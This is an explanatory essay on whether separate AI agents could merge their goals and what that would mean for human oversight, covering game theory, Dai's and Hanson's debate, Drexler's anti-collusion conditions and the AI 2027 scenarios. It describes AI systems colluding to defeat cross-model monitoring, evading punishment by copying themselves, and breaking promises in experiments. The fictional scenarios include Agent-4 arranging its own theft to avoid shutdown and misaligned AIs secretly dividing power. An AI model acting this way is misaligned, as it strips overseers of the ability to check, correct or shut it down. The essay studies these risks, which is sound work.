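# Could separate AI agents credibly merge their goals, and what would human oversight lose if they did?

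## What it means for AI agents to merge their goals

In a goal merger, two or more separate AI agents come to act on one combined goal. They might do this by rewriting their own programs, or by building a new agent together, called a joint successor, and giving it their resources. The idea began as speculation about how very capable AI systems with conflicting aims would deal with one another. It draws on decision theory, which studies rational choice, and on game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

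Many of the checks people use to oversee AI rely on one model to monitor another. For example, one model may review another's code, or two models may argue opposite sides before a human judge. These checks lose much of their value if the models have the same goals.

### Agents, goals and utility functions

An agent here is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of some goal. Because "goal" is a loose word, the theory uses preferences between outcomes instead. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences with both properties coherent. A utility function can represent coherent preferences by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a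 machine that cares only about paperclips, that number might simply be how many paperclips exist.

Few actions guarantee their outcome, so an agent also needs a way to compare gambles. The usual one is expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a sum over all the outcomes an action might have:

EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o)

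Here P is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action A, and U is the utility of that outcome. A plan with a 50% chance of making 100 paperclips and a 50% chance of making none has an expected utility of 50, so the paperclip machine prefers it to a plan certain to make 40. The agent need not actually calculate expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency axioms chooses as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

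It is less clear whether today's AI models have goals in this sense. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes. Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples showed circular preferences (x over y, y over z, z over x). But a model that chooses an outcome on a questionnaire may not work for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models, and these functions predicted about 94 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low, if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51 per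 cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 77 per cent of its comparisons. Utility functions therefore describe what current models choose better than what they strive for, and arguments about mergers mostly concern future agents whose efforts match their choices.

### The paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a merger of AI agents' goals, which he called a "values handshake", in his 2018 essay "The Hour I First Believed". In his example, humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet somewhere between the two galaxies and could fight over the rest of the universe.

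Fighting is a poor option for both. The loser may be wiped out, the winner may end up too weak to face a third party, and both will have spent resources on weapons that could have gone to making paperclips and thumbtacks. A desperate loser might even destroy everything. If both can predict the result, they have little reason to fight. Suppose they agree that the paperclip maker would win with a probability of 60 per cent and the thumbtack maker with 40. They could make peace and divide the territory. Alexander thinks that, if they trust each other, they could do better by both overwriting their own programs with that of an agreed successor, which pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix.

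His main reason is efficiency. Some resources suit paperclips and others suit thumbtacks, and a single owner with both goals can put each to its best use without any trading. A small example with invented numbers makes the gain visible. Let the disputed space consist of two regions, one able to yield 100 paperclips or 40 thumbtacks, the other 40 paperclips or 100 thumbtacks. If a treaty gives the paperclip maker 60 per cent of each region, it ends up with 84 paperclips and its rival with 56 thumbtacks. War offers the same on average even if it destroys nothing, since a 60 per cent chance of 140 paperclips is worth 84, and a 40 per cent chance of 140 thumbtacks is worth 56. (What each party gets if no deal is reached, here the expected result of the war, is the disagreement point.)

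Now let one successor run both regions on a joint utility function:

0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks

The weights, 0.6 and 0.4, set how much each party's goal counts. The first region scores 60 if it makes paperclips and 16 if it makes thumbtacks; the second scores 24 and 40. The successor therefore makes 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, which is better than the treaty by either party's original standard. Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal when no party can do better without another doing worse, which is true of the successor's plan but not of the 60–40 division of each region. The example also shows that weighting goals 60–40 need not produce goods in that ratio.

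A better treaty would have matched the merger here by giving the paperclip maker all of the first region and its rival all of the second. The merger does better in cases that nobody foresaw at signing, because the successor settles each one by the same rule without having to negotiate. Alexander adds that a merged agent would present a completely united front to third parties. But he attaches the condition that the two agents trust each other, which is hard to meet.

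### Why a promise is not enough

Game theorists study the problem of trust with the Prisoner's Dilemma. A game, in the sense of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, consists of two or more players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff function for each player that scores the results. In the story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), the police hold two robbers, Tanya and Cinque, in separate cells. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free. If both confess, both serve a reduced term, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is "cooperating" and confessing is "defecting". With the numbers that the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in a computer tournament, the payoffs are these (the row player's comes first):

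| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player facing a cooperator earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and one facing a defector earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two agents that each maximise their own payoff both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing its move alone. The dilemma is that this equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal, since both players prefer mutual cooperation, which is Pareto-optimal but not an equilibrium. A Pareto-optimal outcome need not be fair, and one player getting 5 while the other gets 0 also qualifies, because any change would lower the first player's payoff.

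Suppose the two agents can talk beforehand and each promises to cooperate. Their promises don't change the payoffs in the table. An agent that believes the other will cooperate still does best by defecting, which earns it 5, so believing the promise gives it no reason to cooperate. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. A credible commitment is a promise that others have good reason to believe, because breaking it is impossible or would not benefit the agent that made it.

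Current language models often break their promises, as the theory suggests they might, but some do so much more than others. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games, several of them many-player relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models broke their publicly announced commitments in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. The researchers had assigned those announcements, so the models arguably never made the promises they broke. In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents made their own announcements, so this problem does not arise. Agents in groups of five wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted, over ten rounds. They broke between 0 and 98.6 per cent of their promises, depending on the game and the model. Where the rates were highest, more than nine in ten of the breaches were already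 in the private plan. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced lasting differences in payoff in mixed groups.

Some breaches left every agent better off. In one game, Llama-4-Maverick agents kept announcing the selfish move and then playing the cooperative one, and all of them did better than at the equilibrium. Still, the experiments show that an AI's announcement alone is weak evidence of what it will do, too weak to justify another agent giving up its own goal.

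A merger addresses the dilemma by changing what the players want. If both agents adopt a joint utility function that weights their two payoffs equally, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each of them, mutual defection 1, and the mixed outcomes 2.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2.5 if the other cooperates and 2.5 instead of 1 if the other defects. This requires no promises or punishment, but it does depend on the weights. At 60–40, mutual cooperation and exploitation of the agent with the lower weight both score 3 on the joint function, and with any more unequal split, exploitation scores higher.

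Merging goals doesn't remove the trust problem, because an agent can fake adopting the joint function. An agent does best by secretly keeping its old goal while its partner sincerely merges. Much of the debate about mergers is therefore about verification, including whether programs that can read each other's code can avoid this dilemma.

### Treaties, mergers, tacit collusion and shared training

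Agents that have merged their goals may behave just like agents that cooperate for some other reason. The differences appear when circumstances change.

Under a treaty, the goals stay separate and the parties bind only their behaviour. Each would still gain by cheating if it could get away with it, so the treaty lasts only as long as its enforcement. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post that came out of work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists arms races, monitoring and other preparations for hostility as burdens on parties that cannot enforce their agreements. A goal merger removes that motive to cheat. If enforcement ended, the paperclip maker under a treaty would go back to making only paperclips, while the successor would carry on with its mix. The post treats merging utility functions as a possible route to reliable alliances, but only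 for agents that are highly transparent to one another and whose goals take some compact form. According to the post, systems built by present methods probably would not qualify.

Collusion is cooperation that benefits the agents involved but defeats the purpose of the arrangement they were placed in, as when competing sellers keep prices high. It is tacit when the sellers make no agreement and each arrives at it by watching the others. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in places with just two competing sellers. Margins rose where both sellers used pricing software and did not change where only one did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the rise at roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three sellers, though the algorithms had no way to communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises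 experiments by Fish and colleagues in which language models also set prices above the competitive level without being instructed to collude, partly because they predicted that rivals would retaliate against a price cut.

Agents with separate goals can still cooperate if they interact repeatedly. Suppose two agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each will defect for good once the other has defected. Cheating then brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, while cooperating brings 3 in every round. If an agent values each round's payoff at a fraction d of the one before, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 3/(1 − d) is at least 5 + d/(1 − d), which means d must be at least one half. Self-interest is therefore enough to make a patient agent cooperate, but not an impatient one. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a patient pricing agent (d = 0.95) with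 one that cared only about immediate profit (d = 0), and the second had no incentive to sustain high prices. Tacit collusion also poses a problem for antitrust law, because a breach generally requires an agreement.

Finally, agents may want the same thing because their makers trained them in similar ways. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility functions of different models grow more alike as the models grow more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start on the ones they chose. Preferences over types of question correlated at about 0.79 between models. For occupational tasks, the correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, with some pairs near zero. When the models had free time and software tools, they chose different activities; some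 drew fractals, and one read astronomy news.

Even a perfect correlation would not amount to a common goal. Tanya and Cinque both want their own freedom, and this puts them in conflict. Two copies of a paperclip maker share a goal if each values all the paperclips in the universe, but they compete for the same wire if each values only the paperclips it makes itself.

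## The case that advanced AIs could merge cheaply

Two companies that want to work together can trade or merge, and both options have drawbacks. Trading partners have to bargain, enforce their contracts and manage without whatever information the other side holds back. A merged company avoids some of these problems but takes on agency costs, which arise because the people who work for an organisation have interests of their own. In *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an online mailing list, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that AIs would face the same choice but find merging much more attractive.

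Dai imagined a joint successor that acts on a weighted combination of the parties' utility functions. It would have no staff with divided loyalties, so the agency costs would disappear. The parties would need to check only once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed function, and Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent, because each merger would capture gains that trade would miss. Minds that cannot build a successor might instead rewrite themselves to share a utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. But Dai noted that this process could stall when only two blocs are left, because there would be no third party to verify the last merger.

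Dai developed the idea in online discussions from 2009 onwards and drew out its consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Dai argues there that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than humans can, and in larger numbers, and gives merging as one example of how they might do it.

### Bargaining and enforcement

People who hold this view split any conflict into two problems. The parties must bargain over which Pareto-optimal outcome to aim for, then enforce the bargain so that neither cheats. Supporters concede that bargaining is hard even for AIs. Nobody has found a generally accepted rule for choosing fairly among Pareto-optimal outcomes, or a clear line between bargaining and extortion. But supporters are optimistic about enforcement. They think two AIs would still have to bargain over the weights in their joint utility function, but would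 not need a court to enforce the result.

How much this helps depends on which problem does more to prevent cooperation. One critic of Dai's 2019 post thought it was bargaining, and suggested that wars happen only when the two sides disagree about who would win. Dai answered with an example. Suppose countries A and B both know that A would conquer B with a probability of 90 per cent, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead, let A take over B on nine of the ten faces, and save the money. But if A loses the roll and nothing binds it, A can go to war anyway. B's chance of being conquered is then

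0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99

which is worse for B than fighting at the start. B could surrender in return for compensation, but A could seize the compensation afterwards. In this case the two sides agree completely about who would win, and they still fight because they cannot enforce a deal.

Dai sees the same problem in everyday institutions. Shirking, infighting and the need for monitoring make large companies less productive. Universities reward academics for publishing papers, which is easy to check, because nobody could enforce an agreement to reward work on the most important problems. These examples are good evidence that weak enforcement causes large losses, but they don't show that bargaining would be a minor obstacle once enforcement became easy.

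Software should make agreements easier to enforce because one program can in principle inspect another's code and memory, and two AIs can both watch the construction of a joint successor. They can also design the successor so that neither gains by cheating during the handover. In Dai's proposal, the successor carries out the agreed plan only if both parties transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts as that party would have acted alone, so a party loses nothing by transferring first. Cooperative game theory, which assumes binding agreements, would apply to dealings between such AIs.

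Software also has ways to cheat that people lack. A person who breaks a contract has only one body for the police to find, while a program can copy itself to machines anywhere in the world. An AI might also write code just to show its partner. In response to a similar worry, Dai argued that very capable AIs would be better at both deceiving and detecting deception, so there is no reason to expect them to cheat one another more successfully than humans do. That is fair, but it also gives no reason to expect them to cheat less successfully, and merging would be easy only if detection improved more than deception.

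### AIs without explicit utility functions

A merger is easiest to picture when each AI has an explicit utility function. Today's models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and any goals they have may be spread through those numbers in a form that nobody can extract. Several critics made this objection to Dai. If AIs have no explicit utility functions, merging their goals seems hardly more feasible than merging the goals of humans.

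Dai replies that a merger does not require a written formula. Two AIs might isolate the parts of their networks that evaluate outcomes and build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the two outputs, though they would probably have to understand those parts to agree on the weights. If that failed, they could negotiate a compromise on values directly and build a successor that holds them. The nearest human equivalent is having and raising children together, but parents have only loose control over how a child turns out and usually keep their property until late in life. The AIs would choose their successor's values and hand everything over at once.

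Dai also expects AIs that improve themselves to end up with explicit values, since these would protect them from manipulation and from gradual changes in their goals. Competition would also favor explicit values. If some AIs had goals too entangled with everything else to separate out, other AIs that were nearly as intelligent but had separable goals could merge and outcompete them. More generally, designers can explore many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds will be much better than humans at coordinating.

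The argument from competition is weaker than it looks. It assumes that an AI gives up little capability by keeping its goals separable, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that something selects for the ability to merge. A company choosing between two designs has little reason to prefer the one that could more easily merge with a rival's AI, so this selection would probably begin only when AIs were designing their own successors. Another critic pointed out that in evolution, cooperative organisms often lose to free riders that benefit from cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the argument concerns only cooperation that some mechanism makes mutual, so it again depends on enforcement.

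Simple goals, such as making paperclips, are easier to state and combine than complicated ones. Dai concluded that if the ability to merge is an advantage, it favours AIs with simple goals over AIs that try to respect everything humans care about.

### What Dai concluded about law and shutdown

One of the two implications Dai drew in 2019 concerns the law. The economist Robin Hanson had compared a future full of highly capable robots to a country where one might retire. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson argued that if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, humans could live well on their savings, so it would be worth making today's legal institutions last. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Human property would then lose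 the protection Hanson hoped for, and working to preserve today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

This conclusion is strongest if the AIs merge completely. If several blocs remained, they would still want rules for dealing with one another. But they could leave humans out of those rules, much as the European powers left Africans out when they negotiated the division of Africa.

The other implication concerns corrigible AIs, which allow people to shut them down or change how they work. Suppose a corrigible AI wants to merge with one that is not. If humans can shut down the joint successor, they can stop it from pursuing the other AI's goal. If they can't, the corrigible AI has helped to build something outside their control. A merger therefore seems impossible, and Dai thinks the same holds for two AIs that are corrigible in different ways, for instance because they answer to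 different people. Many safety researchers hope to make AIs safe without making them less competitive. Dai thinks they must also preserve the AIs' ability to coordinate with others, or these AIs will lose to coalitions they cannot join. The size of this disadvantage depends on how much more AIs gain from merging than from an ordinary treaty, which a corrigible AI could still sign if its overseers approved.

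### Economies of scale

AIs could also avoid conflicts of interest by starting with fewer goals. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai considered a company run by many copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. The copies might all serve the same person, so they would not need to combine utility functions.

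Large firms have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than headcount. Dai blames most of this cost on differences in values, which lead workers to shirk and colleagues to withhold information. Copies of an AI that want the same thing could ask each other for the truth. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why one AGI should not run the whole economy, and suspected that some governments would nationalise everything to try it. *What fully automated firms will look like* makes a similar argument and describes a hypothetical Google in which copies of the chief executive replace all 30,000 middle managers.

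Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling for AGIs that do what their operators intend, but saw several limits to it. In Shah's experience of large companies, the main difficulty was that the plan was too big and complicated for any employee to understand, and explaining such a plan would take a lot of work even among perfectly loyal copies. Dai replied that a firm could run its divisions much like separate companies and step in only where coordination was worthwhile. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem.

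Shah and Dai did not settle the political questions. Shah expected antitrust law to keep companies from absorbing one another, and so worried more about governments that escape their voters' control. Dai thought the law might permit mergers between monopolies in different industries, and that countries which resisted centralisation would fall behind the others. Shah replied that a country does not vanish because its economy is less efficient. Without war, Shah argued, there is no natural selection among countries, so governments would have to see the argument for centralising in advance and trust it enough to act on it. Dai conceded that the model was oversimplified, but still expected rivalry for military power and prestige to push countries towards centralisation. Dai also acknowledged, as a warning about predicting the future from theory, that many Western intellectuals had once expected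 Soviet planning to outperform markets.

Soviet planners had a problem that loyalty alone could not have solved. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge an economy runs on is local, and that no central planner could ever collect it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, put this into a model with a headquarters and two local managers, who invest more effort when they stand to gain more from it. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and let α be the fraction of that value, without the multiplier, that the manager could realise alone. Central ownership is certain to produce more if

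λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could realise half the value alone (α = 0.5), joint direction would have to multiply the value of effort by more than 2.5 to guarantee that central ownership is better. When managers have knowledge they cannot pass on, the economy instead produces more if they own the assets themselves. AI weakens this obstacle by turning local knowledge into data. A shopkeeper once knew the customers better than any distant executive could, but Walmart's sales records now give it much of the same knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, though they accept that some conditions would still favour decentralisation.

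The argument from scale supports Dai's view that AIs could coordinate easily, but it doesn't show that AIs with different goals would merge. A firm that grows by copying one AI will eventually meet a rival that has grown by copying a different one, and the two must still fight, trade or merge.

### Consensus-1 in two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about advanced AI, has produced two pieces of forecasting fiction that show how such a meeting might go. They illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it, since the writers decided what the AIs would do.

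AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario about Agent-4, an American AI whose goals conflict with its makers'. Agent-4 expects its makers to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The leading Chinese AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned, and the two agree to cooperate in what the scenario calls a "corporate merger". Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs form a single organisation that operates throughout the Chinese company.

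Despite its name, this arrangement is an alliance, not a merger of goals. Each AI would still like to cooperate for as long as that is useful and then seize power alone. Neither betrays the other, because neither can win without the other's help. The alliance would fail if one partner became strong enough to act alone.

Later in the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, approach Elara-3, an American AI that is loyal to its makers, and threaten war with conventional and biological weapons. The three agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 gets 25, and Elara-3 gets 25 on behalf of the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they get three quarters of space between them because Elara-3 is averse to risk and to the deaths a war would cause.

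To enforce the deal, the three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1. Publicly, it polices an arms-control treaty between countries. It also upholds the division of space, which the AIs keep secret from almost everyone. At first, enforcement requires governments to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and rely on mass surveillance until factories can produce enough chips that run only Consensus-1, which takes most of a year. Even then, the AIs are not entirely sure that they have built the agreement into Consensus-1's goals.

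This arrangement is a treaty. The three AIs survive and pursue their own goals in separate territories, and Consensus-1, which they built together, enforces the terms.

An AI of the same name has a larger role in an earlier scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In the ending where the United States and China keep racing, the two countries' leading AIs persuade their governments to replace them both with a consensus model that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The new model actually inherits a compromise between the two AIs' misaligned values. This joint successor is a goal merger in the full sense. It has no rival left to oppose it, and it later kills almost all of humanity.

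An appendix to *AI 2027* explains why neither side would cheat halfway through. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its opponent's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the new AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the new AI could either carry out a compromise between the parties' interests or always obey an agreed treaty. They think neither kind can be designed today, but that both would be easy to design once researchers know how to give a superintelligence the goals they choose.

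The two scenarios do not independently support the idea. The 2026 scenario's main author took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying endings without it, and did not know whether its return reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* seven years after he described the values handshake.

### What the argument assumes

For advanced AIs to merge as cheaply as Dai expects, three things must be true:

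- **Their goals can be combined.** Dai soon found cases where a weighted sum fails. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), one AI cares only about whether at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another only about whether at least 60 per cent becomes staples. Given equal weights, a successor would pursue whichever target was even slightly more likely to succeed and ignore the other. The AI with the worse odds, foreseeing this, would refuse to merge.
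- **They can agree on terms.** Dai's proposals make agreements binding but do not produce them. Two AIs that both prefer some merger to war could still fight over the weights.
- **They can verify the result.** Each party must be able to tell what a new agent will actually pursue, and must know that its partner has kept no resources or copies of itself in reserve. Dai's claim that it is easier to check an AI under construction than one already running is plausible for code that someone writes line by line. It is much less certain for a neural network, because its builders can watch every step of the training and still not know what goals it has learned.

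## The case that separate AIs will stay apart or can be kept apart

Robin Hanson, who wanted robots and people to live under the same laws, doubts that AIs will be much better than people at working together. Other sceptics doubt that AIs could trust each other enough to merge, or that an alliance between them would last. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler grants that AIs might have reasons to collude, but argues that designers can choose conditions under which collusion fails.

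### Why shared goals may not be enough

Hanson found it implausible on its face that AIs will be vastly better at coordination, and had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Suppose two paperclip makers have exactly the same goal but cannot communicate. Each must build half of a factory on one of two equally good sites. The factory will make 100 paperclips if both halves are on the same site and none otherwise. If each picks a site at random, they will make 50 paperclips on average. A message or a shared convention would let them choose the same site without any change to their goals.

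The objection puzzled Dai, who blamed most coordination costs on differences in values. A commentator who sided with Hanson said that agents also need to know that they share values, that the others are willing to cooperate, and what they would gain. This commentator expected AIs to get better at all of this gradually, with no sharp break from past trends. A joint successor running in one place would not need conventions to coordinate with itself, but one running on machines scattered across a galaxy would. The disagreement is about whether agents need to merge to act as one. If coordination depends mostly on information and conventions, agents with separate goals might coordinate well, and agents with a shared goal might still coordinate badly.

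In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), Hanson argued that competition between AIs would help keep people safe. People already live among armies, employers and landlords that could hurt them, and competition limits the harm. An army must consider how other armies would respond, and a tenant can move out. AIs that took over these roles would also face AI competitors, and people would have AI advisers. Hanson added that firms and governments are far more intelligent than any individual, yet people don't seem much worse off for having handed them many roles over the past few centuries. Competition would no longer protect people if the competing AIs combined, which Hanson thought unlikely.

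In *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, an online discussion of Hanson's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that humans have often organised coups, so AIs with merely human skill at coordination would probably join one once it was likely to succeed. Hanson answered that AIs start out inside human society, each serving particular people. Kokotajlo replied with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose laws forbid its people to understand European technology. From 1500 the islanders hire European workers and craftsmen, and by 1800 Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the economy. Kokotajlo thought the islanders would be foolish to feel safe because the Europeans had arrived as servants. The story answers Hanson's point about service well, but it is a weaker answer to the doubt that AIs would form a coalition, since the Europeans share languages and institutions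 that AIs with different goals might lack.

Sceptics also question whether reading each other's code would help AIs coordinate. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) compares it to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Reading code would help only if interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, became much better. One reply was that sufficiently intelligent AIs would recognise how much they gain from coordinating. But they could recognise the gain and still be unable to secure it, so the dispute depends on whether AIs can verify what another AI is running and what it wants.

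### Punishment and temporary alliances

An agent that cannot inspect its partner can still threaten to punish it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a patient agent cooperates because cheating brings 5 once and only 1 in every later round. The threat is weaker against software that can copy itself to another machine and return under a new name. Suppose a cheat escapes punishment in this way with probability q and then finds new partners that cooperate with it. Its expected payoff in each later round rises from 1 to 1 + 2q, and cooperating is at least as good as cheating only if

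d ≥ 1/(2 − q)

where d is again the value an agent puts on each round's payoff as a fraction of the one before. With no chance of escape, d must be at least one half. It must be at least two thirds if half of all cheats escape, and about 0.91 if nine in ten do. If escape is certain, no amount of patience is enough.

AIs may also find each other harder to predict than people do, because they can have a much wider range of goals and ways of thinking. They might also lack the human inclination to trust. If every AI could calculate exactly how far to trust each of the others, they might often find that they couldn't trust each other enough to cooperate. This doesn't rule out Dai's proposals, which use inspection instead of the punishment that people rely on. The strength of these objections therefore depends on whether agents that read each other's code can rely on each other.

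An alliance that works today may still break up later. Most far-reaching goals give an agent a reason to gather power and resources, so two agents with different goals of this kind will want the same things. They may cooperate while they need each other, but eventually one will become strong enough to remove the other easily, and will do so. A critic of Yudkowsky's views on AI coalitions (described below) argued that Germany and Japan would eventually have fought each other if they had won the Second World War. The critic also saw no reason to expect all AIs to side against all humans, since one AI might just as well join the humans against another AI. AIs that partly shared human values would have the firmest basis for trusting one another and might form the stronger coalition.

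The weakness of this argument is that humans could lose before the alliance ends. Suppose humans will switch off two AIs unless they act together, and each AI scores 1 if it ends up with the universe and 0 otherwise. If they defeat the humans and then toss a coin for the universe, each expects 0.5, whereas each gets 0 if they don't cooperate. They would be indifferent only if each scored −1 when the other won, and few pairs of goals are such exact opposites.

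The prospect of betrayal is also a motive to merge. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today and will have a 90 per cent chance in a few years. B would like to merge now, with their goals weighted 60–40 in A's favour, before its position gets worse. A would rather wait, unless it fears that B will attack in the meantime. Whether an alliance ends in war or in a merger depends on whether the agents can agree on terms while the balance of power is shifting.

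### Mergers between unequal AIs

In a 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, Gatlen finds the scenario's joint successor implausible because one of the two AIs that build it is much more capable than the other. The American AI, Agent-5, is only months ahead of its Chinese rival, which Gatlen calls DeepCent, but that could be an enormous gap in capability when AI is improving fast.

DeepCent would have some bargaining power, because it could get China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres. Gatlen estimates a 69.9 per cent chance that it has enough influence to make a deal worthwhile if negotiation cost nothing. But the deal would be hard to carry out, because DeepCent can't tell whether Agent-5, which is much cleverer, is deceiving it about the successor. Gatlen compares this to what economists call a lemons problem. Buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones will pay less for any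 of them, so the owners of good cars refuse to sell. DeepCent would likewise want better terms to cover the risk of deception, and Agent-5 might refuse them even if it were honest.

The successor would also need values taken from both AIs. Gatlen thinks a model's values are fused with the rest of its network, and gives a 90.1 per cent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values with over 99 per cent accuracy. During that time, human overseers might become suspicious or somebody else might build a better model. Even an AI that builds a successor alone has reason to hesitate. In the scenario, Agent-4 takes one month to build Agent-5 and give it the right goals. Gatlen gives Agent-4 a 7.4 per cent chance of managing this in reality, and expects an AI with doubts to delay its own replacement. Gatlen describes all these figures as intuitions, so they are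 less precise than the decimal places suggest.

Gatlen suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery. If a fight had a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 per cent chance of DeepCent winning, they could instead agree to a lottery with a 20 per cent chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80 per cent chance of deleting DeepCent. This would double each AI's chance of winning without requiring them to combine their values. The lottery is a version of Dai's ten-sided die, and Gatlen recognizes that it has the same flaw. Without a stronger third party, it is unclear who would ensure that the loser is deleted, or that neither AI deletes the other first.

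Kokotajlo and colleagues explained why neither side would cheat halfway through the handover, but their explanation doesn't help DeepCent find out the new AI's goals. Gatlen's objection depends on whether a weaker agent can verify what a stronger one has built, and whether two goals can be combined into one.

### Drexler's six conditions

Drexler's argument would still matter if AIs turned out to be excellent at cooperating. He imagines people questioning several AIs that are far more capable than humans, none of which they trust. One AI might give a deceptive answer to further its own goal, and the AIs that check the answer might let it through. Drexler assumes that designers can control what information each system receives in training and in use.

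The 2019 report lists five conditions that help collusion and their five opposites. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler's restatement of 2025, has a sixth pair, on communication. Drexler adds that engineers have ordinary reasons to prefer the conditions that disrupt collusion:

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Ordinary reason for the disruptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of actors** | Few | Many | Several systems that propose alternatives produce better answers |
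| **Sensitivity to defectors** | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Varied critics catch poor or misleading answers |
| **Similarity** | Shared histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics have opposing jobs |
| **Communication** | Information flows between any pair | Information flows through few channels | Fewer links mean fewer unwanted dependencies |
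| **Repetition** | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited visibility | Fixed models give stable results |
| **Common knowledge** | All the actors know the above | Actors lack strategic knowledge | Each system gets information relevant to its own task |

Suppose each AI has a 90 per cent chance of joining a deception, independently of the rest, and a single AI that tells the overseers the truth is enough to expose it. A deception that needs two AIs then succeeds with probability 0.9², or 81 per cent, and one that needs twenty succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If the deception needs only a simple majority of the twenty, it is almost certain to succeed. If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90 per cent, the same as for one AI. Extra AIs therefore protect the overseers only if they differ from one another and the deception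 needs all of them.

One critic of Drexler pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small because plotters can more easily find enough people for a coup in a large one. But a coup needs only some of the circle, so the example applies to cases where partial collusion is enough.

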